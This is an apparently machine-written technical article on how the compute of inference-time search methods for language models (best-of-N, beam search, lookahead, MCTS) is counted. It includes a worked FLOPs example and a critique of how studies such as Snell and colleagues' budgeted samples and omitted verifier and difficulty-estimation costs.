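# Units of compute for comparing inference-time search strategies

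## How inference-time search works and how its cost is counted

Inference-time search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model without further training. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question tend to give different answers. Search uses this variation by generating many complete or partial answers to a question and choosing among them. If the selection method is good, a model that solves a problem on one attempt in five can then return the right solution most of the time. Researchers also call this test-time scaling, because accuracy tends to grow with the computation spent per question.

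A search that generates a hundred answers takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as generating one, and possibly much more, since something has to judge the answers. To compare two search methods fairly, researchers have to give both the same budget, measured in some unit. They count generated answers, calls to the judge, nodes of a search tree, tokens, arithmetic operations, seconds or dollars. These counts do not rise in proportion to one another, so two methods with equal budgets in one unit can have very unequal budgets in another, and which method is better may depend on the unit.

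### Generator and verifier

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides an inference-time search system into a part that proposes answers and a part that verifies them. The generator is the model that writes candidate answers or steps of an answer. The verifier, which scores them, can be a program that runs tests on code, a trained model, or a person.

Trained verifiers differ a lot in how much compute they need. An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step, so it can also judge an unfinished answer. Both need only a single pass over the text, and *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls such verifiers discriminative. A generative verifier writes out its own reasoning before it gives a verdict, and that reasoning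 can be as long as the answer itself. If it checks each of N answers M times, the system produces N(1 + M) long texts instead of N.

Snell and colleagues trained their PRM by letting the generator continue many times from each step and recording how often it reached the correct answer. The PRM's score for a partial solution therefore estimates how likely that same generator is to finish it correctly.

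### Five procedures

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier:

1. Generate N complete answers independently.
2. Extract the final result from each and set the reasoning aside.
3. Return the result that occurs most often.

Majority voting works when answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but it fails when the generator gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

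Best-of-N hands the choice to a verifier:

1. Generate N complete answers independently.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

A PRM scores each step of an answer, so the search also needs a way to get one score for the whole answer. Snell and colleagues use the last step's score. They also use a weighted variant that combines best-of-N with voting. It adds up the scores of all answers that share a final result and returns the result with the largest total.

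Beam search brings the verifier in before any answer is complete. In the version of Snell and colleagues it has two settings, the number of candidates N and the beam width M:

1. Generate N candidates for the first step.
2. Score each candidate with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Generate M possible next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
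5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit (40 rounds in their experiments), then choose among the N finished answers as in best-of-N.

Lookahead search changes only the way in which beam search scores a step:

1. Generate N candidates for the next step.
2. Extend each candidate by up to k further steps, stopping early if the solution ends.
3. Score the end of that extension, and assign the score to the candidate step.
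4. Throw the extensions away, keep the N/M best candidates, and go on as in beam search.

With k = 0 this is plain beam search. A PRM's score for a step should be more accurate when the PRM is also given some of what follows from that step. Snell and colleagues generate the extensions at temperature 0 (always taking the most likely token) to reduce noise in the estimate.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from programs that play board games. It keeps a tree whose nodes are partial answers and stores for each node a visit count and an estimated value. One iteration has four phases:

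1. Selection: start at the root and follow the most promising branch down to a leaf.
2. Expansion: generate one or more next steps from that leaf.
3. Simulation: complete the answer from there and score the result.
4. Backpropagation: update the values and visit counts of every node along the path.

*GLIDE* (2026) describes the loop as running until a computational budget is exhausted, which leaves the unit of that budget open. "Most promising" has a precise meaning. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for reasoning tasks, the search at node s picks the step a with the largest value of

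Q(s,a) + c · π(a|s) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the step's current estimated value, π is the probability the generator gives it, N(s,a) is the number of visits to it, and the sum runs over all steps available at s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. A step with few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as its visits increase.

Snell and colleagues regard lookahead search as a special case of MCTS without random exploration. They argue that exploration mainly helps to learn a value function, which a trained PRM already supplies. Many MCTS systems move partway toward this approach by sometimes replacing the compute-intensive simulation phase with a learned value estimate, as *GLIDE* notes. The four phases keep their names, but the compute per iteration changes a great deal.

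### The verifier's score and the true score

Apart from majority voting, all of these methods favor whatever the verifier scores highly. The user wants an answer of high true quality, but nobody knows the true quality during the search, so the methods use the verifier's score as a proxy. The accuracy of this proxy depends on the verifier. A program that checks a formal proof comes close to measuring true quality, while a test suite covers only some of the ways in which code can fail. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes learned verifiers as proxies whose validity depends on how they were trained and how a system uses them.

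An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the verifier overrates it, and picking the highest-scoring answer selects for both. Searching more candidates raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also the chance of finding a wrong answer that the verifier rates above every right one. Such an answer may be unlikely to appear among four candidates but is much more likely to appear among four thousand.

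Overoptimization is the stage of a search at which the verifier's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) identifies it when the average verifier score rises and the average true score falls between one budget and the next larger one. Detecting this requires both scores, so experimenters use questions with known correct answers that are withheld from the search. The definition excludes methods whose accuracy has merely leveled off and methods that only lose to a rival at the same budget.

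True quality need not fall with more search just because the verifier is imperfect. Wahi gives the example of a verifier that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-N still picks the best answer it sampled. Whether quality falls depends on whether the verifier's errors affect answers that the search can reach and will favor. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under certain conditions, which best-of-N meets, the curve of true quality against search effort changes direction at most once. If the curve rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

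As a single method's budget grows, all measures of its compute normally increase together, so changing the unit changes where the threshold falls but not whether there is one. When two methods are compared, however, the choice of unit can affect which one reaches its threshold on the smaller budget.

### What each unit counts, and what it leaves out

The simplest unit is the sample, which is one complete answer from the generator. The generation budget is the number of samples a method may produce for one question. Snell and colleagues also measure their tree searches in samples. Beam search with N candidates per step counts as N samples, because the N steps generated at each level add up to N full solutions. Lookahead search counts as N × (k + 1) samples, because it generates k additional steps for each step. Counting samples leaves out the verifier's work and treats a short answer and a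 very long one as equal.

A verifier query is one request to score a complete or partial answer. Hariri and colleagues budget queries separately from samples. This separation is useful because selection rules that compare every answer with every other need on the order of N² evaluations for N answers. The query count doesn't reflect how much compute each query takes, which varies enormously. *HSRM* (2026) presents a small verifier that uses the generator's stored internal states instead of processing the answer's text again. It needs roughly five orders of magnitude fewer arithmetic operations per candidate than a PRM with 7 billion parameters. Even with the same model, a late call usually takes more compute than an early one because it has more text to process. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), adding planning and verification to tool-using agents multiplied model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and tokens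 by 2.0 to 2.8.

Tree searches often have a budget in nodes or in iterations of the search loop. A node is one partial answer, and expanding it means generating its possible next steps. A node count doesn't measure how much text each node holds, which varies between systems. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys some systems in which a node adds a single reasoning step and others in which each node is an entire solution and edges are rewrites. Iterations also vary in how much text they generate. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) ran two variants of MCTS with the same maximum number of iterations and counted all the tokens they generated, including those on discarded branches. One variant generated 22% fewer tokens than the other with one generator and 42% fewer with a second, though running times were still similar.

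Generated tokens are a finer measure because they reflect the length of answers and the work wasted on abandoned branches. A plain token count leaves out model size and any text the verifier processes without generating output. *CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both. Its total-token cost adds input and output tokens across all models in the system, and its parameter-weighted cost multiplies each model's tokens by its parameter count in billions.

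FLOPs, or floating-point operations, count the arithmetic steps in a computation. They measure a large generator and a small verifier on the same scale and do not depend on the hardware. They leave out the time hardware spends moving data instead of calculating.

Time usually means latency, the seconds between question and answer. Users notice it directly, but it doesn't measure how many machines were running, and each measurement applies only to the hardware and software used. Montgomery and colleagues needed 273 seconds to generate one solution to a competition problem on a single graphics processor, and 288 seconds, only 15 more, to generate four in parallel.

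Cost in money is what a provider charges or what it costs to rent the machines. It covers every component on the bill, but it doesn't show what determines the price. Those factors include the provider's margin and can change even when the method doesn't. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) lists token use, time and price for two models on the same checking task. Gpt-5-mini used about 2,980 tokens per problem and qwen3-30b-a3b about 3,090, a difference of 4%. Gpt-5-mini cost 0.60 cents and qwen3-30b-a3b cost 0.13 cents, but qwen3-30b-a3b took twice as long.

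Published studies have no standard unit of compute. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) counts each function evaluation as one unit, while *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) adds up prompt and generated tokens, including the verifier's. The choice of unit can change which method appears more efficient, even within a single set of results. Zhou and colleagues report two methods with nearly the same accuracy, 82.92% and 82.93%. One generates up to four candidates and sends two of them to a stronger verifier; the other keeps sampling until the leading answer is stable. The sampling method makes fewer model calls (3.5 per question against 5.5), but it uses slightly more total tokens (39,400 against 36,400) and takes much longer (1,018 seconds against 612).

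### Two FLOPs per parameter per token

Researchers rarely measure FLOPs. They usually estimate that a model with P parameters (its learned numbers) performs about 2P FLOPs for each token it reads or writes. This rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The factor of two arises because a language model mostly multiplies matrices of parameters by vectors that represent tokens, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, P includes only the parameters in that part.

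For a search with two models, one adds the two products. Wei and colleagues propose this as a reporting standard:

total FLOPs ≈ 2 · P(generator) · T(generator) + 2 · P(verifier) · T(verifier) + the cost of any external checks,

where T is the number of tokens that each model processes. They ask for running time as a separate entry and call the sum a first-order approximation. The parameter-weighted tokens of Zhou and colleagues are the same quantity in other clothes. Multiplying by two billion turns them into FLOPs, so the 629,900 weighted tokens per question of their strongest routing method come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁵.

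The rule omits attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention needs arithmetic that grows with the length of the text and does not show up in the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues give the fuller formula as

FLOPs per token ≈ 2P + 2 · (layers) · (context length) · (width),

where the width is the length of the vector that represents a token inside the model. For a standard architecture P is about 12 · (layers) · (width)², so the attention term amounts to the context length divided by twelve times the width, as a fraction of 2P. Take a model of width 4,096, which is typical at around 7 billion parameters. At 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds 2%. At 16,000 tokens it adds about a third, and near 49,000 it equals the rest. Kaplan and colleagues could drop the term safely because they worked mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens. For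 models that reason at length before answering, the short rule is too low by an amount that matters. A newer formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also includes a vocabulary term, which counts mainly for small models.

Memory traffic is also missing, even from the fuller formula. A model generates one token at a time, and the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. When the model processes a finished text, one fetch serves hundreds of tokens. Generation is therefore far slower, even though the FLOPs per token are about the same. Montgomery and colleagues used a generator with 32 billion parameters to produce 32 solutions and a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to score them. Verification took 2.0% as many FLOPs as generation, but only 0.1% as much time.

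### A worked example

The following hypothetical example uses round numbers and ignores the prompt. A solution has 10 steps of 100 tokens each. The generator and the PRM each have 7 billion parameters, so by the short 2P rule, each model uses 2 × 7 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token.

Best-of-16 generates 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 tokens, which takes 2.24 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. The PRM then processes the same 16,000 tokens in 16 queries, which takes another 2.24 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. The total is about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Majority voting over the same 16 answers would take half as much compute.

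Suppose beam search generates 16 candidates per step, keeps 4, and continues each of those in 4 ways. With 100-token steps and 10 rounds, it again generates 16,000 tokens, but it queries the PRM 16 times per round, or 160 times in all. If the PRM processes the whole partial solution from scratch at each query, it processes prefixes of 100 tokens in round one, 200 in round two, and so on up to 1,000, for a total of 16 × (100 + 200 + … + 1,000) = 88,000 tokens. Generation and verification together then take about 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 3.25 times as many as best-of-16.

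A model can avoid this extra computation by keeping a key-value cache, which stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it handles only the new tokens at the next query. With cached prefixes, the PRM processes 100 new tokens per query, 16,000 in total, and beam search requires nearly the same amount of arithmetic as best-of-16. The match is not exact because a PRM may need a marker token or two per query. Only the arithmetic is similar, since the server still has to keep the caches in memory and interrupt generation ten times to wait for scores.

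Lookahead with k = 3 extends every candidate by three steps, except near the end. Each candidate therefore requires four steps of text in rounds one to seven, then three, two and one in the last three rounds. That makes 34 steps per candidate slot instead of 10, or 16 × 34 × 100 = 54,400 tokens. The conversion rule N × (k + 1) gives 64 answers, or 64,000 tokens, which overstates the amount of text by 18% here.

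| Method | Generation budget (answers) | Generated tokens | Verifier queries | Tokens the PRM processes | Total FLOPs | Relative to best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 16 answers | 16 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 × 10¹⁴ | 0.50 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 16,000 | 16 | 16,000 | 4.48 × 10¹⁴ | 1.00 |
| Beam search, PRM rereads prefixes | 16 | 16,000 | 160 | 88,000 | 1.46 × 10¹⁵ | 3.25 |
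| Beam search, cached prefixes | 16 | 16,000 | 160 | 16,000 | 4.48 × 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Lookahead, k = 3, PRM rereads prefixes | 64 | 54,400 | 160 | 126,400 | 2.53 × 10¹⁵ | 5.65 |
| Lookahead, k = 3, cached prefixes | 64 | 54,400 | 160 | 54,400 | 1.52 × 10¹⁵ | 3.40 |

MCTS has no row because the compute it uses depends on whether each iteration runs a full simulation or uses a learned value estimate. Suppose an iteration starts from a partial solution of three steps and expansion writes a fourth, using 100 tokens. If a full simulation then writes the remaining six steps, the iteration generates 700 tokens in total. With a learned value estimate instead, it stops at 100 tokens and one query. The same number of iterations can therefore differ sevenfold in generated text.

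The factor of 3.25 also depends on assumptions about caching. For a solution of s steps, scoring every prefix takes (s + 1)/2 times as many verifier tokens as scoring only the finished answer, which is 5.5 times for ten steps. Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, derive this multiple for solutions much like those in the example, with about 1,000 tokens and ten steps. They nonetheless conclude that voting, best-of-N and a form of tree search have comparable running times, because they assume a generator without a cache, which has to process the whole text so far for each new token. In the example, such a generator would process about 8 million tokens, compared with the verifier's 88,000, so the gap between beam search and best-of-16 would shrink from 225% to about 1%. Current serving software does cache, so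 225% is more realistic when the generator has a cache and the PRM lacks one.

A smaller verifier also narrows the gap between beam search and best-of-16. With a 0.7-billion-parameter PRM, beam search that reprocesses its prefixes uses 1.4 times as much compute as best-of-16. A generative verifier widens the gap again, even with perfect caching. If the 7-billion-parameter verifier generates 500 tokens of reasoning per query, it adds 8,000 tokens to best-of-16 and 80,000 to beam search, which then uses 2.8 times as much compute.

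These assumptions are enough to count the tokens that must be generated one after another, but calculating seconds or dollars would also require a specific machine and a price list. Best-of-16 can generate its 16 answers in parallel, so its longest sequential chain is 1,000 tokens. Beam search's longest chain is also 1,000 tokens, with the ten interruptions. Lookahead's is 3,400 tokens, and adding processors would not shorten it.

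In this example, the best-of-N baseline for this beam search depends heavily on the unit of compute. The baseline is best-of-16 at equal samples or generated tokens, best-of-52 at equal FLOPs if the PRM has no cache, and best-of-160 at equal verifier queries. The example contains no accuracies, so it cannot show which method is better.

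## Beam search against best-of-N, counted in generated answers

In August 2024 Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search at equal numbers of generated answers per question. Beam search performed best at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. Later studies have reused their budgets, their sorting of questions by difficulty, their term "compute-optimal" and their method of counting compute, which leaves out several parts of the computation.

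### The experiment and its cost rule

Snell and colleagues generated answers with PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model. The questions came from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, with about 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. PaLM 2-S* solved enough of them for search to be useful and failed on enough to leave room for improvement. Snell and colleagues also expected search to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty is in the reasoning.

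They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, a public set of human judgments on the steps of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-N easily found answers that this PRM overrated, probably because PaLM's solutions differ from GPT-4's. So they trained a PRM on the generator's own solutions, using 16 solutions per training question and 16 continuations from each step. Best-of-N, beam search and lookahead all used this PRM and chose their final answers with the weighted variant of best-of-N.

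Under the rule given above, the budget is N samples for best-of-N and beam search, and N × (k + 1) for lookahead. The largest budget in the comparison was 256.

Beam search ran in two settings, with either M = 4 or M = √N continuations for each surviving partial solution. The settings are the same at a budget of N = 16. At N = 256, the search with M = 4 keeps 64 partial solutions after each step, while the search with M = √N = 16 keeps only 16, so it relies more on the PRM's top choices. Lookahead ran with k = 3 in both settings and with k = 1 in the square-root setting.

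### Where beam search gained and lost

With few generations, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. The margin shrank as the budget grew, and at high budgets beam search often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues then sorted the 500 questions into five equal bins by PaLM 2-S*'s single-attempt success rate, estimated from 2,048 samples per question. Within each bin they compared best-of-N with beam search (M = 4) at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the two easiest bins, beam search lost accuracy as the budget rose, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth bins, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest bin, no method made much progress. Over all questions, the two methods perform about equally at a high budget because beam search's losses on easy questions offset its gains on harder ones.

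They attribute this to how often the generator succeeds without help. On easy questions, many samples are already right and the PRM mostly judges them correctly, so selecting more strongly for its score mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder questions, the generator rarely reaches a correct solution by chance, so guidance at each step helps more than the PRM's mistakes hurt.

Beam search's decline on easy questions doesn't depend on the unit of compute, because beam search with 256 candidates takes more compute than with 4 on any reasonable scale. The exact size of the decline is less certain. Each bin holds about 100 questions, so a measured accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points, although testing both methods on the same questions removes some of that noise when comparing them.

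The outputs also suggest that the search was exploiting the PRM. Some heavily searched solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others had only one or two steps, which can leave out reasoning the question requires. In one published example, about converting between invented units called daps, yaps and baps, the solution reaches the correct answer, 40, with a PRM score of 0.92. The generator then keeps adding lines such as "And we're done!", and the PRM scores most of them at about 0.9. Those scores are defensible, since adding such a line after a correct answer hardly changes the chance that the answer is correct, but they do not steer beam search toward solutions that stop.

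### Choosing the method by difficulty

Since the better method depends on the question, Snell and colleagues propose choosing it question by question. For a question q and a budget N, they define the compute-optimal strategy as the setting θ that makes a correct answer most likely:

θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of P(answer is correct | θ, N, q).

Nobody can evaluate this for a new question whose answer is unknown, so they replace the question with its difficulty bin. For each bin and budget, they find the search setting that did best on one half of the bin's questions and measure its accuracy on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two results. This keeps them from choosing and testing a setting on the same questions.

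They build the bins in two ways. "Oracle" difficulty uses the known correct answers to compute the generator's success rate. "Predicted" difficulty uses the PRM's average score over the same 2,048 samples, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The main result is that the adaptive strategy needs up to four times fewer generations than best-of-N. With 16 generations, it comes close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. The text says it can "nearly outperform" best-of-N, a weaker claim than the abstract's "more than 4×". *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the version published at ICLR, gives the pair as 32 and 128 in a figure caption but as 16 and 64 in the text. At higher budgets, the strategy loses some of its advantage when it uses predicted difficulty, but its accuracy continues to improve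 when it uses oracle difficulty.

The plot supporting this claim compares the adaptive strategy with majority voting and best-of-N, but not with beam search used on every question. Beam search alone beats best-of-N at small budgets. Some of the saving at 16 generations may therefore come from beam search itself, which needs no estimate of difficulty.

In a separate part of the study, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the generator to improve on its earlier attempts, with up to four of them in its prompt, and again chose the mix of sequential and independent attempts by difficulty. This strategy did outperform best-of-N, with 64 samples against 256. But the number of samples is a poor measure of arithmetic here, because a revision with four earlier attempts in the prompt involves about five answers' worth of text. A cache helps little, since the oldest attempt drops out each time. If all answers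 have the same length, a chain of 64 revisions processes as much text as 310 independent answers. On easy questions, where purely sequential revision worked best, the strategy could therefore use slightly more FLOPs than best-of-N with 256 samples.

### Costs outside the budget

The largest omission from the count is the 2,048 samples used to estimate difficulty. Including them, the strategy that nearly matches best-of-64 takes 2,064 generations, about 32 times as many. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they left this compute out for simplicity, since they wanted to show what good allocation could achieve, and they write that it would be a problem in production.

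They suggest that a system could use the same samples both to estimate difficulty and to search. That doesn't help when the estimate takes 2,048 samples, because anyone who has 2,048 scored answers can already run best-of-2,048. To save anything over best-of-64, the estimate and the search must together take fewer than 64 samples, so a search with 16 leaves fewer than 48 for the estimate. Forty-eight samples would measure a success rate near 50% with a standard error of seven percentage points, which is good enough for rough bins, but they would use up the entire saving. Their other suggestion, training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone, is more promising. Until such a predictor exists, the factor-of-four saving applies only when the difficulty is known without drawing extra samples.

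PRM training is also outside the budget. If solutions average ten steps, sampling 16 continuations from each step of 16 solutions to each of 12,000 questions produces about 31 million continuations. Best-of-N and beam search share this one-time compute, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. It does affect a comparison with majority voting, particularly for someone who has only a few thousand questions to answer.

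The PRM's compute during the search is harder to judge because Snell and colleagues count it differently in the two versions of their study. In the 2024 version, they leave it out of the compute budget. In the 2025 version, they state that querying the verifier doubles the compute of every method and that their analysis accounts for this. A uniform doubling cannot change how best-of-N and beam search rank, but the doubling is uniform only if the PRM caches its intermediate results. In the ten-step example above, beam search with 16 candidates uses as much compute as best-of-52 when the PRM has no cache, so its advantage over best-of-64 shrinks from a factor of 4 to about 1.2.

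If beam search's answers are about as long as those of best-of-N, counting these queries as compute can only make beam search compare less well. It could erase beam search's lead at small budgets, and it would widen its deficit at large ones. The finding that beam search does worse at large budgets is therefore more secure than the finding that it does better at small ones.

The verifier charge also enters a comparison that Snell and colleagues did make in FLOPs. They asked whether it is better to search with a small model or to pretrain a model about 14 times larger and take a single answer from it. They estimate 6 FLOPs per parameter for each training token and, in the 2024 version, 2 per parameter for each generated token. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the totals match when the small model's inference compute per question grows by a factor of

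M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14, the small model may generate about 258 answers per question at R = 0.16, but only about 16 at R = 22. A heavily used model has less room for search because the savings on pretraining are spread over more questions.

In 2025 Snell and colleagues raised their inference estimate to 4 FLOPs to include the verifier, which changes the 3 in the formula to 1.5. They also halved their three values of R, so the allowances stayed at about 258, 63 and 16 answers, but each now applies to a model that gets half as much use. The new formula also counts verifier compute for the larger model, which gives only one answer and needs no verifier. Leaving that compute out would reduce the small model's allowance at the heaviest workload from about 16 answers to 9.

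In both versions, search with the small model does better than the larger model on easier questions and at light workloads, and worse on hard questions and at heavy workloads. For PRM search, the published differences range from a relative gain of 19.1% to a relative loss of 52.9%.

### Why lookahead did badly

Lookahead search should score steps more accurately than beam search, and yet it generally did worse. Snell and colleagues give two reasons. The extra steps use up budget, and a stronger search exploits the PRM's errors more. Their plot can't separate these explanations because it places each method at its charged budget, where lookahead has far fewer candidates than beam search:

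| Budget in answers | Candidates in beam search | Candidates in lookahead, k = 1 | Candidates in lookahead, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 64 |

At a budget of 4, three-step lookahead has one candidate and nothing to choose between.

It would help to plot the same results by number of candidates (or beams). The curve for k = 3 would move left by a factor of four, and the curve for k = 1 by a factor of two. Lookahead with 64 candidates would then be compared with beam search with 64. If lookahead scored higher, the extra steps would be improving the selection, and its poor results in the original plot would be due to the compute those steps use. If the curves coincided, the extra steps would be useless. If lookahead still scored lower, the extra compute could not be the explanation, since this plot doesn't count it.

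In that last case exploitation would be the most likely cause, but lookahead might also be choosing steps badly. It scores each step by a single continuation at temperature 0, so a sound step gets a low score if its most likely continuation contains a mistake. The average PRM score of the final answers could distinguish the two causes, because exploitation should produce high scores with low accuracy, while badly chosen steps should lower both.

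In the 2025 version, Snell and colleagues judge lookahead more cautiously, writing that it might do better with larger budgets or with a value function trained online through MCTS. By then the original result had influenced other work. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests neither lookahead nor MCTS, citing the inefficiency of multi-step sampling.

### When samples are proportional to FLOPs

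The best defence of counting samples comes from *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of search. Language models propose equations for biological and materials data. Each proposal is a short Python program, and its score depends on how well it fits the training data. The budget N is the number of proposals, and Lin and colleagues argue that a budget in FLOPs would be equivalent.

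The argument applies the 2P rule to one proposal, which gives 2P(L_in + L_out) for the tokens read and written. P is constant because the model never changes. The lengths vary little, since each prompt contains the same template and at most one earlier program, and each output is another program of similar size. Every proposal then costs at least some amount c_min and at most some amount c_max, so that

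c_min · N ≤ total FLOPs ≤ c_max · N.

Lin and colleagues add that c_min is close to c_max in practice, and that verification is either negligible or the same for every method.

Without those additions, the inequality doesn't establish much, because two searches with the same N can differ in FLOPs by a factor of c_max/c_min, which could be large. Comparing methods requires the average FLOPs per answer for each one. If a method reaches a given accuracy with a quarter as many answers as its rival, it also uses fewer FLOPs unless each of its answers takes at least four times as many on average. A rough estimate of FLOPs per answer is therefore enough to confirm a large advantage in samples, but may not be enough to confirm a small one.

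Equation discovery meets the conditions well, because each proposal gets exactly one evaluation under any search method. The experiment on MATH meets them only partly. It uses one generator, but the PRM is a fine-tuned copy of that generator, so the compute it uses is far from negligible. Beam search also runs the PRM after every step, while best-of-N needs it only after the answers are finished. Answer lengths may differ too, because beam search sometimes produced padded or truncated solutions.

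A budget of 64 answers means the same thing whatever the hardware, the caching or the size of the PRM, so another laboratory can reproduce it exactly. But it doesn't fully describe the resources used. Lin and colleagues list token lengths, verifier running time and idle hardware among the things it omits. In one of their comparisons, making 32 proposals per round instead of one cut the running time from 7,622 seconds to 1,586, and accuracy on the training data rose from 0.965 to 0.984.

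### Other generators and other PRMs

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in February 2025 with open models. Their generators came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and their seven PRMs had 1.5 to 72 billion. The budgets were mostly 4, 16, 64 and 256, and the questions came from the same set of 500 MATH problems and the harder AIME 2024 competition. Besides best-of-N and beam search, they tested diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which divides the budget among separate trees and runs a small beam search in each, so that the whole search cannot narrow to one highly scored opening.

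The choice of PRM changed the ranking. Best-of-N was usually the best method on MATH with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, but the tree searches did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. For Llama-3.1-8B, searching with the weaker PRMs gave lower accuracy than majority voting, which uses no PRM. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs trained on other models' solutions. Such a PRM makes more mistakes on the generator's text, and a search that uses it at every step can get stuck on a bad path. Snell and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training the PRM on PaLM's own solutions, so beam search's early lead in their results may not carry over to a PRM trained on another model's solutions.

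The size of the generator mattered as well. Liu and colleagues define difficulty by fixed success rates instead of equal bins, because strong models find most of MATH easy. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76.2% of the questions more than 80% of the time, so nearly four of five equal bins would contain only questions that it almost always gets right. With fixed thresholds, the best methods were:

| Generator size (parameters) | Easy (solved 50–100% of the time) | Medium (10–50%) | Hard (0–10%) |
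|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

The PaLM results agree with the row for small generators but not with the row for 72 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong generator doesn't need a verifier to select its individual steps. It also has less to gain from any kind of search. The best strategy raised Llama-3.2-1B from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH, and Qwen2.5-72B from 83.8% to 91.8%.

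Snell and colleagues cite this study as an independent reproduction of their main findings. That description is fair for the claim that search can substitute for a larger model and for the dependence on difficulty, but the ranking of beam search and best-of-N held only for some generators and some PRMs.

Liu and colleagues also tested, in passing, the assumption that answers have similar lengths. At the same budget and with the same generator, searches guided by one RLHFlow PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as searches guided by another. The first PRM was trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens, the second on solutions averaging 237. One example problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With the PRM trained on shorter solutions, beam search generated 890 tokens and answered 660, which contains a forbidden digit. With the other PRM, it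 generated 2,419 tokens and gave the correct answer, 2220. Each PRM gave the final line of its own search's answer a score of 0.81.

Searches with Skywork-PRM-7B and with the Qwen2.5-Math PRM of the same size reached almost the same accuracy at equal sample budgets, but those with Skywork generated fewer tokens. Skywork's efficiency advantage therefore appears only when compute is counted in generated tokens rather than samples.

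Leaving out the verifier also affects the comparison in that paper's title, between small models that search and a very large one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues put the inference compute of Llama-3.2-3B with search at 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, below the 4.25 × 10¹⁷ of Llama-3.1-405B answering once per question. The smaller model was also more accurate on MATH (75.6% against 71.4%). They follow the 2024 accounting method, which counts only the generator's compute. A PRM with 7 billion parameters that read the same text once would add about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, bringing the small model's total to 2.4 times that of the large one. The small model would still use far less compute once pretraining is included.

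A larger comparison in December 2025 found worse results for beam search. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on three sets of AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Beam search either got worse or stayed flat as the number of beams grew. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, accuracy dropped sharply beyond two beams.

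This does not replicate the PaLM result, because the method is different. The beam search of Agarwal and colleagues uses no PRM and keeps the partial answers to which the generator itself assigns the highest probability. Exploitation of a verifier can't explain its decline. The study does offer a useful check on sample counting, since it reports the tokens used by beam search with eight beams and by majority voting over eight answers:

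| Generator | Tokens, beam search | Tokens, majority voting | AIME 2024 accuracy, beam search | AIME 2024 accuracy, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 107,000 | 106,000 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34,800 | 32,000 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
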